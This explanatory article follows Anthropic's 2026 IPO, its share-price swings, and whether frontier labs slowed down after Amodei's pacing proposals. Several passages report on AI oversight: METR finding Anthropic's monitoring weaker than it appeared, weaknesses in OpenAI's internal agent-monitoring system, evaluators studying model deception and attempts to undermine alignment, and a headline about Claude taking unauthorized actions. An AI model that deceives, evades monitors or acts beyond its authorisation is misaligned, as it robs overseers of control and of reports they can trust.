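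Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson offered Roytburg an explanation for the split. If AI kept improving exponentially, he said, Microsoft, Amazon and Google would go on building data centres to meet demand. If progress slowed, they could stop building and "just digest what they have". Nvidia would lose orders, but the three companies' revenue could keep growing while their spending fell, much as Amazon's cash flow surged when it cut back on new warehouses after the pandemic.

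Luria still doubted that the companies were really slowing down, but even a small change in the likelihood of a slowdown can move share prices. If a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, investors who thought one was ten percentage points more likely than they had on Friday would value the shares 3% lower.

Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought investors had misread the news. He wrote that if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and China would not slow down. The Chinese developer Z.AI raised $5 billion that weekend. On Ives's view, Anthropic would lose its lead by slowing down unless the limits applied to everyone, whereas according to the capture argument a slowdown would protect that lead.

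The S&P 500 had recovered from the fall by 9 October at the latest, because it was still slightly above its pre-essay level on 16 October, after its worst week since June. Chip shares fell far more in October than in September. The Philadelphia index lost 15.7% over eight consecutive sessions, its longest losing streak since 2008, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026). Investors were worried then about the cost of financing data centres and about higher interest rates. Even so, the Nasdaq Composite closed at 26,430.89 on 19 October, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026), compared with about 26,333 on the Friday before the essay.

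None of this shows what the essay did to the value of Amodei's own company, because Anthropic had no public share price in September.

### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

By early November the valuation under discussion had dropped from around $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and some potential investors thought even that was at the high end. *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (Reuters, 6 November 2026) cites four people familiar with the talks. They said investors doubted that Anthropic could start its roadshow the following week in time for a November listing, and wanted a lower price before committing.

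The backlash in that headline was largely about data centres. Voters in many states had just backed measures to limit their construction, and AI shares had fallen for two days after the midterm elections of 3 November. Investors were also concerned about Anthropic's losses and its large commitments to suppliers. The company had left its October revenue blank in its updated filing, and investors were waiting for the figure to see whether growth had picked up after slowing in recent months. They could learn little about these matters from the company's warnings about human extinction.

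Anthropic went ahead on 10 November with a range of $70 to $78. To work out what a share price implies for the whole company, one needs a share count, and press reports used two:

- Dow Jones Market Data put Anthropic's market value at $999.5 billion at the low of 24 November, when the shares touched $75.61, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*. That implies about 13.2 billion existing shares.

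- Inquisitr's valuation of nearly $1.5 trillion at the offer price implies about 18 billion. This count appears to be "fully diluted", meaning that it adds shares the company may have to issue later, for instance to employees with options or to holders of convertible notes.

The table applies both counts to the main prices. The resulting valuations closely match those in the press, including the $1.3 trillion at the first close reported in Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026).

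| 2026 | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November, price range | $70–$78 | $0.9–1.0 trillion | $1.3–1.4 trillion |
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, opening trade | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
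| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.4 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

Headlines often mixed the two. A reader who saw "more than $2 trillion" for the opening and "$1.3 trillion" for the close would think the company had lost over a third of its value in a day, although the share price had fallen 13%.

Orders were much stronger than the doubts of 6 November had suggested. Anthropic sold 980 million shares instead of 825 million, at $83 each, about 6% above the top of the range. That brought the fully diluted valuation back to $1.5 trillion, the figure some investors had resisted 12 days earlier. The banks then used their option to take more shares, which raised the total proceeds to $93.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Faisal also lists a separate private placement of $26 billion. Anthropic accepted a lower valuation than it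 had hoped for in September, but with the placement included, it may have raised more than the $100 billion it was then considering.

Revell noted in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) that up to 20% of the offering was for individual investors, or about $16 billion at the offer price. If dramatic warnings help to sell shares, these buyers seem most likely to respond to them, because they have less time than a pension fund to study the accounts.

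Amodei sold more than 3.37 million shares on 20 November for over $280 million, Reuters reported, citing a filing. The price of about $83 a share was well below the previous day's close, which suggests that he sold at the offer price as part of the offering. A 10% higher offer price would have earned him about $28 million more. He therefore had a personal interest in the price that day, though a sale of this size does not prove that he shaped his warnings around it.

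### The first two weeks of trading

The shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and rose as high as $114.99, according to CBS News. Buyers briefly valued Anthropic at the $2 trillion it had considered in September. The price fell to near $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17, up 17%, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

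Major US indexes hit seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed because of worries about AI's prospects, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). By the end of the week, the S&P 500 and the Dow had each fallen at least 10% from a recent high, and Nvidia had had its worst week since 2008. Nvidia's shares jumped nearly 30% on Monday 23 November, after the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Other AI shares rose too, but Anthropic missed the rally.

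On 24 November the shares closed below the offer price for the first time, and that week they fell as low as $73.85. Reuters pointed out that SpaceX fell below its offer price after about a month and Facebook after two trading days, so an early drop is a poor guide to how a company does later.

The shares recovered just as quickly, rising about 16% on Monday 30 November to $106.45, their highest close so far, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 2 December they had gained 34% in a week, as Moadel noted in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (2026). He thought insiders' sales and the end of their lockups would test whether the price could hold, since both would put many more shares on the market.

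### Do these numbers show that warnings sell shares?

Anthropic warned of catastrophe and then completed a record IPO. Supporters of the marketing argument could cite that sequence, but several other things changed between September and December, some pushing the price up and others pushing it down.

- **Fear of a bubble** made investors wary of the whole industry. The data centre company CoreWeave lost 15.5% in one day in October, and an Australian company, Firmus, called off its own IPO that month, according to ABC News' *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (2026). But the same fear gave Anthropic a reason to sell quickly. Nearly 400 companies listed in the United States in 2021 and only 71 the next year, after investors began to worry about a recession.

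- **Financing costs** were rising. Anthropic had $6.2 billion of debt, and its leases and other contracts committed it to spending about $900 billion over several years, $70 billion of it within a year. Expensive borrowing makes such a company worth less to a buyer and makes it keener to raise money by selling shares.

- **Political threats** grew after the midterms. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Texas and Georgia elected governors who had vowed to stop new data centres. Senator Elizabeth Warren had also written to Amodei in October to warn that the IPO could bring risk into the financial system. Since the new officials would not take office until January, November was a good time to sell.

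- **Revenue growth** gave investors an ordinary reason to buy. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times the $4.6 billion it took in during the whole of 2025.

- **Scarcity** helped as well. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to list on its own, and Altman told Semafor that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Index funds, which buy whatever is in the index they follow, may have to take up to 30% of the shares offered by the end of the year, by an estimate from the analytics firm Intropic. Their managers will buy whatever Amodei says about danger.

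The September fall in chip shares and the November demand for Anthropic shares are therefore easy to reconcile. Nvidia earns money from AI developers' spending, and Anthropic is one of those developers. The news was also different. In September investors were reacting to the idea of a slowdown, whereas in November they were buying shares in a company that had said in its prospectus that it would not limit its own pace unless others did.

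The two events also measure different things. A fall over a weekend shows how much investors' opinions changed, while an offer price reflects their overall view of Anthropic. If they would have valued Anthropic at $1.6 trillion had its chief executive never mentioned danger, his warnings cost it $100 billion, even though the sale broke every record. If they would have valued it at $1.4 trillion, the warnings added $100 billion. The sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, but nobody can observe what the valuation would have been without the warnings.

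A warning can even make a product seem more powerful and still lower the share price. In an invented example, a warning persuades investors that Anthropic's future profits will be 10% larger than they had thought. It also persuades them that there is a 20% chance of government limits that would halve those profits. The company's value changes by a factor of

1.10 × (0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.99,

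a fall of 1%. The marketing argument is right about the first effect here, but the second cancels it out. With a 10% chance of limits instead, the value would rise by 4.5%. The result depends on how seriously investors take the threat of regulation, and by mid-September they had heard Trump reject a slowdown.

Anthropic's prospectus had more than twice as many pages of risk factors as SpaceX's, and its shares rose 17% on their first day, compared with 19% for SpaceX's. The extra warnings made no obvious difference, but the comparison is rough, because a first-day gain mostly reflects how cautiously a company and its banks set the price, and because Anthropic's shares started trading on a much worse day for the market.

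Investors' response to the calls was easier to test once Anthropic's shares were trading. By 1 December Amodei had repeated his call for pacing in a new essay, and the shares were still climbing, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). This suggests either that his calls do not frighten shareholders or that shareholders did not expect anyone to act on this one. However, the shares had just risen 16% in a single day, and an effect of one or two percent would be too small to detect among movements of that size.

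The same week, Rob Oliver, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, began covering Anthropic and recommended the shares. He called the company a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears", which is about as close as anyone on Wall Street came to using fear to sell the shares, and it came from an analyst rather than the company. Oliver also thought investors were "too bearish" about AI, so he evidently did not think fear had been pushing prices up.

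### The protest and the press

About a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on the day of the listing against its race to build more powerful AI, AFP reported in *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). Hundreds had joined the July march that also stopped at Anthropic. The protesters took the danger at least as seriously as Amodei does and concluded that his company should not be building the technology. If Anthropic's warnings are advertising, they also lead some people to want its products shut down.

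Some commentators thought the listing had exposed Amodei's motives. In the New Republic article *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* (2026), Virginia Heffernan quoted his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which said it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book". This is Wall Street slang for praising investments one already owns. "But surely Dario is talking his book now," she wrote. The filing that showed his $280 million sale came out three days later and confirmed that he had a large financial interest. But Heffernan's phrase fits his promises of cures for disease better than it fits his request for slower progress.

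James Moore of *The Independent* took the warnings as a reason for caution, writing that the shares carried risks beyond the chance that buyers might lose their savings. The Week's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes him comparing the listing to the heroine of the *Terminator* films reading in the financial pages that Skynet, the company behind the killer machines, had joined the Nasdaq.

*The Economist* suggested that Anthropic might soon ask investors for more money. That seems plausible, because the $93.5 billion from the offering would cover the $70 billion of computing and infrastructure spending due within a year, but only about a tenth of the $900 billion that Anthropic has agreed to spend. Unless its revenue grows fast enough to pay for the rest, Amodei will be issuing future warnings while his company is trying to raise money again.

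## Have the companies slowed down since?

By early December 2026, Anthropic had delayed one training run by at least six weeks and paused the release of new frontier models to the general public. No public measurement yet showed progress slowing at Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. That month, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had in 2024 and most of 2025.

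Amodei announced most of Anthropic's restraints on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Before then, only the September promises about outside evaluators were specific enough to check.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic acted on its promise within five weeks, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff, about a quarter of its technical team, got company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). As promised, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face.

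METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The promise therefore expanded an existing arrangement, which made it easier to keep.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, partly because of ties METR itself disclosed. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the team studying Anthropic's research speed. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

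METR's October and November reports are the best evidence so far on whether these ties soften its findings. Several were unwelcome to Anthropic.

### What METR found

METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 20 October. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

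If the models are safe because their capabilities are limited, they become less safe as they improve. METR's next publication was about how fast the models were improving.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models for the analysis.

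The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR placed Anthropic's models, including some never released, on a timeline and compared how fast their scores rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty:

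- Other defensible ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

- The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

- Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later rise.

- Benchmarks consist of tasks with clear instructions and answers that can be graded. Progress on them may not carry over to open-ended work.

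METR also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of its team settled on twice the old rate, but METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, as Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Taken literally, this means that without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated those answers as very loose evidence.

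Readers cannot check the central conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said publishing the material could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to verify. Anthropic's stated reason is a good one for a company that wants frontier development to slow down, but a company protecting its trade secrets would make the same redactions.

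METR's access revealed one discrepancy. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version of the same report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

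Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had named this allocation as one of three things outside evaluators should monitor. The company also expected its figures to shift if developers coordinated a slowdown. METR's embedded team may still examine the allocation, but the dropped check is so far the clearest gap between what Anthropic said evaluators should do and what it let them do.

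METR's estimate supports Amodei's claim in September that AI progress had sped up, although METR dates the change to late 2025 and he dated it to the summer. The estimate cannot show whether his essay changed anything, because METR finished its work on 29 October, before the training delay that Amodei later announced.

### The November essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned his September proposals into a five-principle outline for American legislation. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

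1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training the model or using it internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.

2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a defined process that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions.

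3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, to judge whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as described.

4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

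5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reached certain levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The main change from Anthropic's June proposal is that the rules would cover training and internal use as well as release.

The waiting period is the most original part. Amodei wrote that companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. He also wrote that models might one day build their own successors with no human intervention or understanding, which he thought no company should allow. He uses the waiting period to separate the two. It slows each turn of the cycle and gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. The cycle still continues, so Anthropic could follow the plan it gave investors of using AI to build better AI.

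Lifland supported the first three principles and liked the waiting period, but wanted a longer one. He disagreed with the fifth principle and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to check than a capability threshold, which requires somebody to judge whether safety has kept up. METR's October review shows how weak the evidence for such a judgement can be, even when the reviewers have good access.

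Amodei also addressed two subjects that critics had raised in the autumn. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that companies that fail to take reasonable care should remain liable even if they comply with AI regulations, and that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". The second position differs from an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

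### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei described several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei called them experiments, not permanent commitments.

| Step | What Anthropic says it is doing | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Keeping each model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for 14 days after training | Safety and security researchers can use the model at once |
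| Training delay | Moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January or later | Other research continues |
| Staff | Moving over 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, after dozens moved earlier | Includes several of its most senior capabilities leads |
| Security | Restricting the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models, and fixing over 18,000 security issues | Makes models harder to steal or misuse, without directly slowing their development |
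| Releases | Holding back new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse | Applies to general release |

Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had caused it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It may well be the delay of more than a month that Anthropic mentioned in its prospectus, since both concerned the theft of model weights.

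In Lifland's model, the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A probable reason is that researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay and could use them when the run starts. Anthropic's contracts commit it to spending about $70 billion within a year, or roughly $8 billion in an average six weeks. The delay would cost less than that, because Anthropic can use the machines for customers or other research while it waits.

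The 14-day waiting period should have more effect, because it applies again with each new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests it using a simulation of AI progress built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project. In that simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The effect is limited because a company can continue its research with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

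In September Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock found that the 60-day wait produced about 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting. At that rate, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months after every new model. The required wait would probably be longer, since the 60-day wait produced less delay per day than the 14-day one. Lifland's estimates for the 14-day wait are similar, with a delay of about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all office work. But he used the same model of AI progress, so the agreement adds little confidence.

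The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the offer tiny. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who wants to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop, and he now thought 85 was more accurate than 50.

Transferring staff may set Anthropic back more than either delay. A hundred people is only about 2% of its workforce, judging by the LinkedIn figures from July, but they come from the teams that make its models more capable. Anthropic had made a similar move before the September essay. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that certain criteria had to be met before they could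 go back.

The pause in releases reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) did Anthropic little commercial harm when it began. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 only weeks earlier, and on 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first, ahead of OpenAI's best model. Holding back a successor could become expensive if a competitor overtakes Fable 5.2. The wording of the pause also allows Anthropic to give new models to selected partners, as it and OpenAI had already done.

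### OpenAI and SpaceX

Altman had promised evaluators much the same access as Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them described their terms:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI sets the scope of their access, but Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

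- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site. Its staff will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.

Such limits help explain the complaints, reported by NPR, that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agreed with the critics, though he praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit any. Evaluators with a fixed subject and an end date will mostly find problems in the areas OpenAI has agreed to let them examine, while an employee can follow up a worry unrelated to the original assignment.

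METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its internal agents. Their findings cover the system as it was up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, though METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

OpenAI also proposed a way to measure the pace. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

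On 4 December Anthropic published its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still produce a far more capable agent. OpenAI held back that later stage in August, so its slowdown would not have shown up in the measure it now proposes.

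Musk made no pledge in September, and xAI was still expanding that month. The evaluators' autumn announcements concerned Anthropic and OpenAI. When OpenAI's policy chief described private talks with other developers, he named Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not SpaceX.

### New models and computing capacity

The companies did not noticeably slow their releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, then announced two stronger models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI was selling products built on GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis ranking in late October.

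Release dates are a poor guide to the current pace of research, because companies finish training a model well before they sell it. The models released in November may reflect decisions made before Amodei's essay, and a decision in November to slow down would not affect the models on sale until some time in 2027.

Anthropic's prospectus lists about $900 billion of leases and other spending commitments, nearly 14 times its annualised revenue in July. Commitments of that size show that the company expected to need far more computing capacity in the coming years, whether for training or serving customers. The $517 billion of computing contracts reported for the 11 months to August covers different things, so subtracting it from the $900 billion would not show how much Anthropic signed after the essay.

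### Did governments help?

Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, negotiate with China and let companies coordinate with each other. By early December, governments had done only a small part of this.

In the autumn, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The White House also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. The hotline could help both governments contain an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds. In October, the Trump administration dismissed the request for an antitrust exemption for coordination between companies as "moat-digging".

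Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how much of Amodei's outline they would put into law:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

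- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei wants, but it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, after the period Amodei gave in his September forecast of a possible AI botnet, which was March to September 2027.

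### Was this what pacing meant?

Amodei never proposed a halt or promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. The training delay and the 14-day wait go beyond what he promised in September. Other companies have also begun to respond. OpenAI let in evaluators of its own, and Anthropic matched OpenAI's disclosure of loss data within weeks. This is roughly what Amodei means by a "race to the top", though OpenAI disclosed the data first.

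METR's estimate also helps illustrate his idea of a pace that "will still seem fast." If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it did before October 2025, halving that speed would return it to the pace of 2024 and most of 2025, when few people thought AI was moving slowly.

Amodei's own figures imply that progress would have to run at half speed or less to gain the time he wants, but nothing so far suggests a slowdown that large. In the published modelling, Anthropic's 14-day wait gains a little over a month. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead by example, which pushes its competitors to go faster as well as to be more careful.

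Anthropic has not done more to slow down because it needs others to join. That does not explain why it stopped METR from checking how it divides its computing power, since it could allow the check without slowing down at all. Repeating METR's measurement in 2027, with the division of computing power included, would show whether the transferred staff and the delayed training run had changed the pace.
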